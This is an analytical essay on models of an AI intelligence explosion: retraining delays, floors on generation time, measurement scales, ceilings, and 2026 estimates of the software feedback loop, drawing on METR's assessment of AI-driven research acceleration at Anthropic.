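Leading AI systems took about three months to train in early 2025, according to Tom Davidson in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). New leading models came out one to two years apart. Companies use that gap to run experiments at various scales, generate artificial training data, test ideas and train models they never release, according to Denain and Wu in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026). The final run comes after this work, so a full round of improvement takes longer than the run itself.

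Epoch AI finds that training runs for notable models, excluding those adapted from existing models, have also lengthened by a factor of 1.2 a year since 2010. Singular growth through retraining would require the length of runs to shrink towards zero.

This trend is weak evidence that training time has a physical minimum, because developers choose how long to train. Eth and Davidson describe the length of a run as a compromise between the value of finishing early, the price of compute and the expected change in that price. If progress became very fast, a model could be out of date by the time a long run ended, so companies would have good reason to prefer shorter runs.

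### Improving a model without retraining it

Eth and Davidson's other reply is that developers could avoid long training runs. They could improve scaffolding and prompts, fine-tune a finished model with a shorter training run, or find ways to modify parts of it. They cite an analysis in which single innovations of this kind often helped as much, in particular fields, as using five times more training compute, and a few helped as much as using 100 times more compute.

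Those large gains could matter a great deal in the first months after full automation, but it is less clear that gains built on the same model could continue indefinitely. Eth and Davidson also observe that fine-tuning is taking longer and becoming more important for developing new abilities, so this route may cause delays too. They accept that every approach that avoids long training runs could fail.

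### Making training cheaper and faster

Developers could also use better algorithms to shorten the runs. Suppose a run takes two months and researchers then make training 30 times more efficient. Eth and Davidson suggest using part of this gain to make the next run three times faster and the remaining factor of ten to train a larger system. The next run would then take 20 days. If every round brought another thirtyfold gain and developers split it the same way, all the runs together, including the first, would take 90 days.

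Training runs can keep getting shorter without approaching zero length. Runs of 60, 45, 37.5 and 33.75 days, continued in the same pattern, approach 30 days. Eth and Davidson therefore go too far when they say that runs could approach zero length as long as each is "somewhat faster than the last". Adding chips also can't shorten a run without limit, because a run consists of many updates to the model, each of which builds on the one before.

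Davidson estimates how much retraining would slow an intelligence explosion if training runs could keep getting shorter. His central guess is that software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. Training time must then also halve, or it will hold up the faster research. Developers can halve it by using one more doubling to train an equally capable system with half the compute. The whole cycle therefore becomes twice as fast after about six doublings instead of five.

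Retraining adds surprisingly little to the total time. If each round brings one doubling of software and the first round is equally long with or without retraining, all the rounds together take 19 per cent longer with it. Retraining matters more when acceleration is rapid. If the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of software, retraining makes it double only with every two, and all the rounds together take 71 per cent longer.

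Davidson also built a simple spreadsheet model that starts when AI has just taken over all AI research and software is already improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. Developers use half of a fixed stock of compute to look for better algorithms and the other half to retrain the AI continuously. The table shows how many months the model takes to reach infinity.

| Doublings of software that double the pace | Without retraining | Initial training run of 30 days | Initial training run of 100 days |
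|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

In the spreadsheet, retraining makes the explosion two to three and a half times as long. The effect is larger than in Davidson's simpler calculation, which assumes that developers have already been shortening their training runs as research sped up. The spreadsheet instead combines very fast research with a training run of ordinary length. Retraining is therefore a more serious obstacle if full automation arrives suddenly.

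From these results, Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in less than ten months, unless training runs have already shrunk to a month or less or developers can make large gains without retraining. He calls the work a rough research note. It shows how much retraining would slow an explosion, but its main weakness is that neither calculation sets a minimum training time. The spreadsheet reaches infinity only because better algorithms are added to training continuously.

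Even if no run could ever be shorter than a week, the loop might still go a long way before it reached that limit. If each halving of run length takes six doublings of software efficiency, as Davidson has it, cutting a run from 90 days to one week would take 22 doublings, which would make software more than four million times as efficient.

### Phases of an explosion with a floor

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. If they have a floor, and each round multiplies A by the same factor, he expects an explosion to pass through four phases:

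1. People do the research, and A grows exponentially.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls, so A grows faster than exponentially.
3. The generation time reaches its floor, and A grows exponentially again at a much higher rate.
4. A approaches some upper limit and levels off.

Suppose each round doubles A, the first round takes 12 months, and each later round takes a quarter less time than the one before. If rounds could keep getting shorter forever, A would become infinite after 48 months. If no round can take less than one month, A grows 4,096-fold in those 48 months and by the same factor every year after that, until it nears its limit. A curve that reaches infinity at 48 months would fit most of the first four years well, but it would not fit the later growth at all.

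The third phase is exponential only because each round multiplies A by the same factor. Ord finds this plausible but gives no derivation, and he accepts that other patterns are possible. In the delayed version of Jones's equation, the factor stays constant only if r is exactly 1. If r is above 1, the gain per round keeps growing, so progress continues to accelerate even though the delay never gets shorter. If r is below 1, progress slows. A minimum generation time therefore rules out a singularity but not an intelligence explosion.

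The length of a development cycle limits how quickly acceleration can build up. In Burtsev's model, the effect of a small extra improvement can grow over one cycle by at most the reproduction number. If that number is 1.5 and a cycle takes half a year, as he assumes, the effect can grow at most 2.25-fold a year. More researchers or chips bring the system closer to this limit, but only a shorter cycle or a higher reproduction number can raise the limit.

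### A tenfold speed-up without an explosion

Ord thinks self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, according to the summary of a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin. But he warns that a simple speed-up could also be dangerous. If AI sped up progress tenfold and its curve otherwise kept the same shape, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

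If AI progress became ten times faster, safety research, decisions inside companies and society's response might not speed up nearly as much. Each new model would also be a bigger step beyond the last, so people would have fewer chances to learn from the harm that moderately capable systems cause. A company three months behind the leader would be behind by what used to be two and a half years of progress, which would make it more likely that one developer wins outright.

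Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for later training on problems whose answers a computer can check. These reports would help outsiders notice when rounds get shorter, but they would also need to include the gain from each round, because in the squaring example progress becomes hundreds of times faster while the generation time stays at six months.

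## What a model must assume to be applied to present AI

To report the gain from each round of improvement, a company needs a measure of AI that makes gains at different levels comparable. In the growth equations, this measure is the number A. Anyone who applies the equations to real AI must say what A is and make assumptions about the shape of the feedback, who does the research and how much room for improvement is left.

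### Measuring the quantity that grows

Thorstad argues that exponential growth in computing power brings at best linear gains in performance. The main evidence for this claim is *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), which compares the performance of computer systems in five fields with the computing power they used.

| Field | Gain from ten times more computing power |
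|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points |
| Go | 246 Elo points |
| Temperature forecasts three days ahead | Error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale |
| Oil exploration | Success rate of new wells higher by 43 percentage points |

The protein figure comes from only five systems. The oil figure comes from one company, BP, after Thompson and colleagues discarded three others for lack of good data.

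As Ord points out, the growth in chess and Go is linear because Elo ratings use a logarithmic scale. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so 242 points multiply them by about four. Measured by odds, progress is exponential, though the odds still grow more slowly than computing power.

The other three measures have a fixed limit. Forecast error can't fall below zero, and protein scores and success rates can't exceed 100. Nothing with a maximum can grow exponentially for long, so these measures would show slowing progress even if the intelligence behind them were growing exponentially.

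Thorstad makes a stronger argument when he asks what a large increase in intelligence would mean. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. Anyone who thinks intelligence rises in proportion to hardware must accept that computers became 33 million times more intelligent, and explain why that would make them better at designing AI. Models of algorithmic efficiency avoid this problem because they measure AI labour instead of intelligence.

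A change of scale can also turn super-exponential growth into ordinary exponential growth. If A grows double-exponentially, for example, its logarithm grows only exponentially.

Changing the scale of measurement usually doesn't remove a singularity. If dA/dt = A² and A is 1 at time 0, A passes 10, 100 and a million before becoming infinite at time 1. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, those levels are only 1, 2 and 6, but this measure also becomes infinite at time 1. Ord calls two measures similar if each grows without limit whenever the other does. If one of them has a singularity, the other has one at the same date.

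The growth exponent p depends on the scale used to measure A. If p is 1.2 for A itself, then on a logarithmic scale the exponent is 0.2 times the natural logarithm of A. This exponent stays below 1 until A has risen 148-fold, even though the process was heading for a singularity from the start.

A modeller can avoid part of this difficulty by measuring a whole feedback loop. Suppose a 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency raises a capability index by 2 per cent, and each 1 per cent rise in the index raises research effort by 0.3 per cent. The loop's strength is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. Replacing the index with its square root changes the two numbers to 1 and 0.6, but their product is still 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues note that the choice of capability scale cancels out in this way. But efficiency and research effort, at the two ends of the loop, still need fixed units.

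### When a measure becomes infinite and AI does not

Engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures. Ord uses this measure to show that a singularity can be harmless. In one example, an AI system's accuracy rises by one percentage point a month.

| Month | Tasks done correctly | Average number of tasks per mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 95% | 20 |
| 9 | 99% | 100 |
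| 9.9 | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100% | infinite |

The last column follows the growth equation exactly, with p = 2, so extrapolating from that column alone would correctly predict a singularity in month 10. That singularity means only that the system stops making mistakes on these tasks.

Ord calls such cases "coordinate singularities", a term from physics. The first mathematical description of a black hole, in 1916, contained an infinity at the black hole's edge, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from their choice of coordinates. The infinity at the centre remained when they changed coordinates.

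The AI theorist Marcus Hutter described a similar case in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012), in which a chess program's skill, *s*, rises steadily towards 1, the value for perfect play. If skill is measured as 1/(1 − *s*) instead, it becomes infinite on the day the program becomes perfect. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because a program at 1 is only slightly better than one at 0.999.

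METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes in half its attempts, is somewhat like a time between failures. Ord argues that an infinite horizon would mean only that a system could do the kinds of task in the benchmark with perfect reliability, however long they were. Such a system might still be unable to keep learning, learn from few examples or think creatively. The horizon also measures the length of tasks rather than the system's speed, so its growth would not necessarily shorten the rounds of AI research. Even a horizon that was clearly heading for infinity would therefore be weak evidence of an intelligence explosion.

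Equal multiples of the horizon may not represent equal progress either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily with length outside this range. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A system whose underlying skill improved at a constant pace would seem to speed up as its horizon entered the range between two and 30 minutes, and to slow down as it left.

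*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. It adds that the time horizon depends on which tasks are chosen and which human times are used for comparison, and it treats the horizon as a useful summary of one benchmark, not a universal constant.

### Constant returns and the limits of local measurement

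The growth equation and Jones's equation are both power laws, so they assume that a 1 per cent rise in A has the same percentage effect at every level of A. Without this assumption, we could infer little about the effect at distant levels of A from measurements at today's level.

Two hypothetical processes start at A = 1 with k = 1. The first has a growth exponent of 0.5 until A reaches 100, and an exponent of 2 from then on. It takes 18 units of time to reach 100 and becomes infinite 10 units later. The second has an exponent of 2 until A reaches 100, then an exponent of 1. It reaches 100 in just under one unit of time and then grows exponentially, with no singularity. Anyone who extrapolated from measurements below 100 would wrongly predict no singularity for the first process and a singularity for the second.

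Ord explains why measurements, which can only cover a finite range, cannot settle whether growth will lead to a singularity. His test depends only on the total time growth takes to reach infinity, so fast growth at some levels can make up for slow growth at others. Finite measurements cannot settle his conditions on generation time either, because those conditions concern infinitely many rounds.

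He still counts an exponent above 1 as some evidence for a singularity and one below 1 as some evidence against. He also suggests watching whether the exponent is rising or falling, and how far generation times could shrink. Near the threshold, even these checks may not help, because tiny differences change the outcome and measurements of AI are rough.

This problem affects sceptics as well as proponents. Thorstad's reasoning against Chalmers's Turing example also implies that an estimate of r slightly below 1 doesn't show that returns will stay low.

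Local measurements are more useful for assessing an intelligence explosion that need not reach infinity. If the exponent stays above 1 from today's level to 100 times that level, progress will accelerate over that range, whatever happens afterwards. Cunningham and colleagues do not assume constant elasticities, and they consider even a temporary acceleration notable.

### Applying data on human research to machines

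The estimates of r come from years in which people did most of the research. To use them for automated research, a modeller has to assume that discoveries get harder for machines at the same rate as for people, and that machines duplicate each other's work as much as people do.

Thorstad gives a good reason to expect research to keep getting harder. He compares it to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. The difficulty comes from the pond, so machines would face it too. He makes an exception for the part of the slowdown in human research that comes from each generation having more existing knowledge to master, since machines are good at that.

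Even a small difference between human and machine researchers could change whether r exceeds 1. The chess program Stockfish had a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, which put r a little above 0.8. If a fifth of the rising difficulty came from human limits on learning that machines did not share, β would fall to 0.38 and r would rise to just above 1.

An error in the other direction is equally possible. Copies of the same AI model may think alike and repeat one another's work more often than human researchers do. If this lowered λ from 0.7 to 0.45 while β stayed at 0.5, r would fall from 1.4 to 0.9. Machines may also run out of discoveries within their reach, as in Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model.

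The shortcut of dividing efficiency growth by growth in research effort also depends on steady progress. Cunningham and colleagues consider steady progress a reasonable benchmark for the past but do not expect it to hold if self-improvement changes the pace. The method therefore becomes unreliable when an explosion begins.

### Adding human and AI effort together

Most models also need a single number for research effort. Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, experimental compute and AI researchers into one total, which grows at the average rate of the three, weighted by spending. If a company spends 40 per cent of its research budget on staff, 50 per cent on experiments and 10 per cent on running AI researchers, and these inputs grow by 5, 10 and 50 per cent respectively, total effort grows by 2 + 5 + 5 = 12 per cent.

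The weights are correct only if the company divides its budget in the most productive way. Otherwise, they reflect what the company believes each input contributes. The calculation also assumes that running out of easy discoveries affects all three inputs in the same way, an assumption that allows evidence about people to be used for AI.

The equation for research labour, L = C·A, is simpler still and, as Ord notes, counts only AI labour. Suppose a laboratory has 100 human researchers, and AI systems doing the same kind of work add the equivalent of N more. A 1 per cent rise in AI efficiency then raises total effort by only N/(100 + N) per cent. With human staff and compute fixed, growth accelerates only if that fraction exceeds 1/r.

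| r | Share of research effort that AI must supply | AI labour needed alongside 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100 |
| 1.4 | 71% | 250 |
| 1.1 | 91% | 1,000 |

The usual condition, r above 1, is enough only when AI does nearly all the research. A laboratory where r is 1.4 and AI supplies half the effort works twice as fast as before, but its progress isn't yet enough to keep it accelerating.

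The table treats human and AI work as interchangeable. If some tasks still need people, adding more AI labour eventually makes little difference, as in the model by Aghion and colleagues. A single total then doesn't describe the laboratory's effort well. Cunningham and colleagues suggest directly measuring how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable. This would not require knowing how the inputs combine, although the result could still change as AI improves.

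### How far away the ceilings are

Even a model with the right exponent will mislead if little further progress is possible. Ord lists several limits that an intelligence explosion could reach.

| Ceiling | Why progress might stop there |
|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Perfect reasoning can't replace experiments or predict chaotic systems |
| Intelligence from available resources | The solar system has only one star, and expansion beyond it is slow |
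| Type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of the physical limits |
| Type of algorithm | The best possible neural network may use compute far less well than some other design |
| Training data | Much knowledge is hard to put into words or depends on context |
| The first self-improving system | Its own weaknesses may stall it early |

An intelligence explosion would stop at the lowest ceiling, so it could end well below the limits of intelligence, and two explosions could end at different levels. People discussing self-improvement sometimes go straight to the first row and imagine a system that knows everything.

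A ceiling also weakens acceleration long before progress reaches it, so a modest exponent produces a large acceleration only if the ceiling is extremely high. Suppose p is 1.2, A starts at 1, and the speed of improvement is also multiplied by 1 − A/K, where K is the ceiling. The growth rate then peaks when A is a sixth of K. If the ceiling is 10 times the starting level, the growth rate rises by only about 3 per cent before it falls. With a ceiling of 1,000 it rises 2.3-fold, and with a ceiling of a million it rises about ninefold.

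Thorstad emphasises physical limits. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing them more densely causes overheating. These are serious obstacles to better chips, but a software-driven explosion uses a fixed stock of chips. Its ceiling depends on how much more efficient software could become. Davidson and Houlden put this at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, but their range is largely guesswork.

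Intelligence may have an upper limit even with unlimited computing power. Hutter describes a formal measure that gives every system a score between 0 and 1, equal to its average performance across all possible environments, with simpler ones counting more. An ideal system called AIXI gets the highest score. No real computer could run AIXI, but real systems could come ever closer to it.

A maximum score doesn't by itself rule out an explosion, since people may be far below it. Hutter thinks they probably are, because he sees no good reason why humans should be near the top, but he can't exclude that possibility. Tiny differences near the maximum might also decide which of two competing systems wins.

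### A framework for testing the conditions

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, tried to turn such assumptions into tests that companies and regulators could run on records of power use, bandwidth, data and benchmark scores. Their main test is the familiar one of whether the growth exponent p is above 1. Capability doesn't have to follow the growth equation exactly, because a lower limit on the speed of improvement is enough to predict a singularity and an upper limit is enough to exclude one.

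The model splits the exponent into one part for better algorithms and others for compute, data and energy. This would help show whether acceleration came from software or from spending. But the model first measures the growth of compute relative to capability, and later relative to capital. The two measures are interchangeable only if capital and capability grow in proportion.

A separate test uses the limit that power, cooling, memory and bandwidth place on how much information a data centre can process each second. Jafari and colleagues multiply this limit by a factor, Φ(I), for how much more the same processing achieves as AI capability, I, increases. With the limit fixed, they can rule out a singularity if Φ rises no faster than in proportion to I. If Φ rises as I², capability in the model can still reach infinity on a constant supply of power. The test therefore needs a measurement of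 Φ, which describes the feedback in dispute, as well as engineering data.

The capability scale causes more trouble because it has an upper limit. It divides a system's errors on each of a set of tasks by the lowest achievable errors and averages the logarithms of these ratios, with zero set at a reference date. If errors on that date are ten times the minimum, even a perfect system scores only ln 10, or about 2.3. Capability can't become infinite unless errors fall below their supposed minimum. The only singularity still possible is the framework's second kind, in which the speed of improvement becomes infinite while capability remains finite.

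The choice of zero point for capability also affects the exponent, although Jafari and colleagues state that their results do not depend on it. Suppose the speed of improvement rises by 22 per cent with every unit of capability. At level 4 the exponent is 0.8, which counts as safe. If an earlier reference date makes the same capability level 6 instead, the same data give an exponent of 1.2.

Their statistical rule is risky too. It allows a certificate that no singularity will occur if the physical test is passed and there is no convincing evidence that p is above 1. Noisy data rarely provide convincing evidence of anything, so poor measurement would make a certificate easier to get. A regulator should instead require convincing evidence that p is below 1, and even that would cover only the levels measured so far.

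Suppose the true exponent is 1.2 and each measurement of speed is off by about 20 per cent. Under the paper's formula, an 80 per cent chance of detecting acceleration at the usual 5 per cent significance level takes about 150 independent observations if capability doubles over the period, but only 14 if it rises tenfold. Waiting for a tenfold rise makes the test practical, but in the meantime the exponent may change and much of the acceleration may already have happened.

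Jafari and colleagues apply the framework only to stylised cases, without real data. To use it, a company would need years of results on a fixed set of tasks, a scale with a justified zero and no built-in maximum, and records of how fast AI improved when compute, data and staff did not grow. The company would also have to estimate how much capability each unit of processing adds at different levels.

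Cunningham and colleagues ask for data that companies could provide more easily. The most important are how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside AI companies, how those companies divide research spending among people, experiments, data and AI labour, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They also propose a randomised trial to measure how much researchers' productivity rises when they have more capable AI. Repeating the trial with each new model would show whether the feedback is getting stronger.

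## Whether AI in 2026 meets the conditions

Companies have published only fragments of these data, so any test of the growth condition in 2026 has to rely partly on assumptions. The starting condition is easier to check because it requires only that AI noticeably speeds up AI progress.

### A calibration of the feedback loop

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of the software feedback loop by multiplying three numbers:

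returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency

If the product is above 1, AI progress can keep accelerating without any growth in staff or compute.

Cunningham and colleagues set the returns to research, r, at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Across models, this index rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows 2.7-fold, or about 4.5 points per doubling. They assume that better algorithms raise the index as much as extra compute does, so the third number is 6.5.

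They have almost no evidence for the second number, so they calculate that it would have to be 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each additional point on the index must raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

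The paper makes a rough comparison with February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its first coding agent. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, and Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than 3.7 Sonnet. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded, which gives the loop a little under 0.6 of the strength it needs. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

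Software progress can become several times faster without meeting the growth condition. With a loop of this strength, if researchers make AI 10 per cent more efficient, the improved AI eventually adds enough research for another 5.6 per cent, then another 3.2 per cent, and so on, for a total of about 23 per cent. In the same model, if staff and research compute keep growing at their usual rates, a loop of constant strength s eventually multiplies the pace of software progress by 1/(1 − s), which is 2.3 for this loop and ten for a loop of strength 0.9.

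### The weakest inputs

The response of research effort to capability is the least certain number, because it comes from employees' estimates of their own productivity. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. People may overestimate their gains, for example, by counting all the time AI saves on extra tasks that were not worth doing before and whose results have little value, according to METR's (2026) survey of technical workers.

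Experiments can underestimate how much AI speeds up programmers. METR (2026) repeated an earlier study that had found AI slowed programmers down, and concluded that its new estimate of the speedup was probably too low. This was because some developers withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, and some of the keenest users of AI probably did not take part.

The calculation also combines figures from two different models. The fourfold gain comes from a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, but the 16-point distance comes from Opus 4.8. The loop's strength would be 0.75 if the right distance were 12 points, and 0.45 if it were 20.

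The returns to research are also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year, but the estimates they cite range from 1.5-fold for small training runs to tenfold for all software improvements together. With the rest of the calculation unchanged, the lowest estimate gives a loop strength of 0.2. The highest gives 1.2, which would mean that present AI already meets the growth condition. But the highest estimate covers more kinds of progress, so a fair calculation would have to include all the effort that produced it.

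Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had risen a hundredfold in six months. If the amount spent on running AI researchers started at 5 per cent of research spending and grew a hundredfold over a whole year, while the rest tripled, the returns to research would be 0.86 instead of 1, and the loop's strength would fall to about 0.5.

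Cunningham and colleagues consider the figure of 6.5 the best measured of the three, but it depends on better algorithms and extra compute having the same effect, which Gundlach and colleagues' experiments put in doubt. Given such large uncertainties on both sides of the threshold, it is unsurprising that 49 per cent of the draws in Tadepalli's separate simulation produced an explosion.

An average over 16 points can also hide a rising trend. If AI made staff 1.5 times as productive over the first eight points and raised this to four times over the next eight, the loop's strength would have risen from 0.3 to 0.8. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is probably rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their calculation also leaves out the slower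 feedback through revenue and investment, which could supply some of the missing strength.

### A much lower estimate

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam, writing on the blog Noahpinion in September 2026, thinks the loop is much further from the threshold. He says it would have to become 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which implies a present strength of 0.1 to 0.2. He still expects extremely rapid progress compared with other technologies, and says that better data could change his mind.

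Cunningham and colleagues' equation gives similar results with two plausible changes. The first counts staff productivity as only part of research effort, since researchers also need compute for experiments. The second replaces the fourfold gain with a twofold one, the upper end of the range in METR's survey of technical workers. The table below keeps the 16 points and the other two numbers fixed.

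| Gain in staff productivity | Weight of labour in research effort | Strength of the loop | Increase needed to reach 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | All | 0.56 | 1.8-fold |
| 4-fold | Half | 0.28 | 3.6-fold |
| 4-fold | One third | 0.19 | 5.3-fold |
| 2-fold | Half | 0.14 | 7-fold |
| 2-fold | One third | 0.09 | 11-fold |

Ho and Whitfill inferred the weight of one third from OpenAI's research budget. Cunningham and colleagues accept that a gain in staff productivity overstates the gain in research effort. They used the full fourfold figure because even this generous assumption left the loop below the threshold. Their 0.6 is therefore closer to an upper estimate for the period than to a central one, as long as r is about 1.

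Naam's range of 0.1 to 0.2 is a reasonable estimate of the average since early 2025. It is harder to reconcile with what happened at Anthropic late in that period, because a feedback loop of that strength would eventually speed up software progress by only 11 to 25 per cent.

### How far AI has sped up Anthropic

The best evidence on the starting condition comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and spending on running AI agents. It also interviewed about 15 employees.

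METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare how fast the company's models improved before and after October 2025. The pace after that date was 1.9 times the earlier pace, though other choices of data and method give different results.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's published figure for its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 |
| METR, including newer unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
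| METR, with other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, including models from other companies | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The two rows for other methods and other companies' models come from Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). They show that the 95 per cent interval understates the uncertainty, because it assumes the method of analysis is correct. A value of 1.1 would leave hardly any acceleration to explain.

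Infobae reports that METR also warns that the index may exaggerate the improvement in AI's usefulness because it covers tasks whose results are easy to check. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80 per cent of the present acceleration to AI, with considerable uncertainty, and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

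Outsiders can't check this attribution because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would help competitors go faster.

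Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private about how much AI had sped up its research. In an August report, it told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version of that report, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company gave a central estimate just below two and said it might plausibly have passed that mark. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators.

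Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company reaches it when capabilities improve, or it expects them to, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation of research is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold, but agrees that catastrophic risk from them was low.

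A threshold of this kind, like the starting condition, concerns how fast progress is, not whether the acceleration can sustain itself. If METR is even roughly right, Anthropic has met the starting condition. Even if the company's progress had become only 1.3 times as fast, with AI still responsible for 80 per cent of the increase, AI would be adding about a quarter to the original pace.

### Whether the speed-up will compound

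Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, draws a much stronger conclusion from METR's findings. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the removed evidence. She argues that doubling the pace of progress requires a far larger gain in research labour:

1. Capability depends on software and training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. To allow for uncertainty, she uses 2 to 3.
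2. Finding better software takes both labour and experiments. If the two count equally and compute for experiments grows no faster than before, labour must become 4 to 9 times as productive, the square of the speed-up in software.
3. Faster progress also uses up easy discoveries sooner. After several months of it, the gain in labour needed to maintain the pace may be about tenfold.

A tenfold gain is close to what Anthropic's employees report. Those using its most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A few months earlier, when using Claude Mythos 5, they had reported half that gain.

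The match is weaker support than it seems, because the employees were answering informal polls on Slack, which METR treats as very weak evidence. Cotra's second step also depends heavily on the assumed weights. If labour counted for two-thirds of research effort instead of half, tripling the speed of software progress would require labour to be 5 times as productive, rather than 9.

Even a tenfold gain in labour would not show that the growth condition holds. If labour has half the weight in research effort, that gain raises research effort 3.2-fold. This increase, spread over the 16 points in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, gives an average loop strength of about 0.5. The average would be lower if the newest internal models score well above Opus 4.8.

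Reported productivity recently doubled, from about six times to 12 times, which could imply a stronger loop. Taken at face value, and with labour given half the weight in research effort, this doubling would meet the growth condition if the models that produced it were no more than about 2.3 points apart on the index. If labour made up all of research effort, the gap could be as large as 4.5 points.

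Cotra says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The result depends mostly on that condition. Software progress would settle at twice its old pace if the loop strength were 0.5, but would keep accelerating beyond that if the strength were above 1. METR's main figure compares average progress before and after October 2025, so it cannot be used to tell these cases apart. That would require knowing whether the pace kept rising over the following year.

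The public data can't settle this either. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that released models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by progress at the old rate, but argues that newer, unreleased models rule this out. Those models make that explanation less likely, but they cover only a few months, and models trained that close together may share the same breakthrough.

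METR looked for obstacles that would stop further progress over the next 12 months and found no significant ones in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments. It has little confidence in this result because its view of the obstacles changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic removed METR's analysis of the obstacles, which is most directly relevant to the growth condition.

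METR's findings still make Naam's estimate look too low for late 2026. If AI caused most of a near-doubling in overall progress, the loop was probably stronger than 0.2 by then. But a sudden improvement in coding agents could have raised the pace temporarily, and the gain would fade as the easiest discoveries ran out.

The speed-up surprised many forecasters. In a study METR published in August 2025, AI experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that effective compute, which combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency, would grow three times as fast by 2029. Forecasters with strong records gave 8 per cent. The capabilities index rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so METR's figure of 1.9 suggests that one company had moved about halfway from the old pace to three times that pace within 14 months.

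### How much of the research AI can do

AI's share of the work has grown very quickly. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote a few per cent of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80 per cent in May 2026. With only high-level human supervision, AI completed 1 per cent of the company's research and development work in March 2026 and 26 per cent in August. OpenAI and Google describe similarly wide use but give fewer numbers.

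The amount of code written is a poor measure of the speed of research. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Some of the increase may come from longer code that does the same thing, and more code doesn't help a researcher who is waiting for an experiment.

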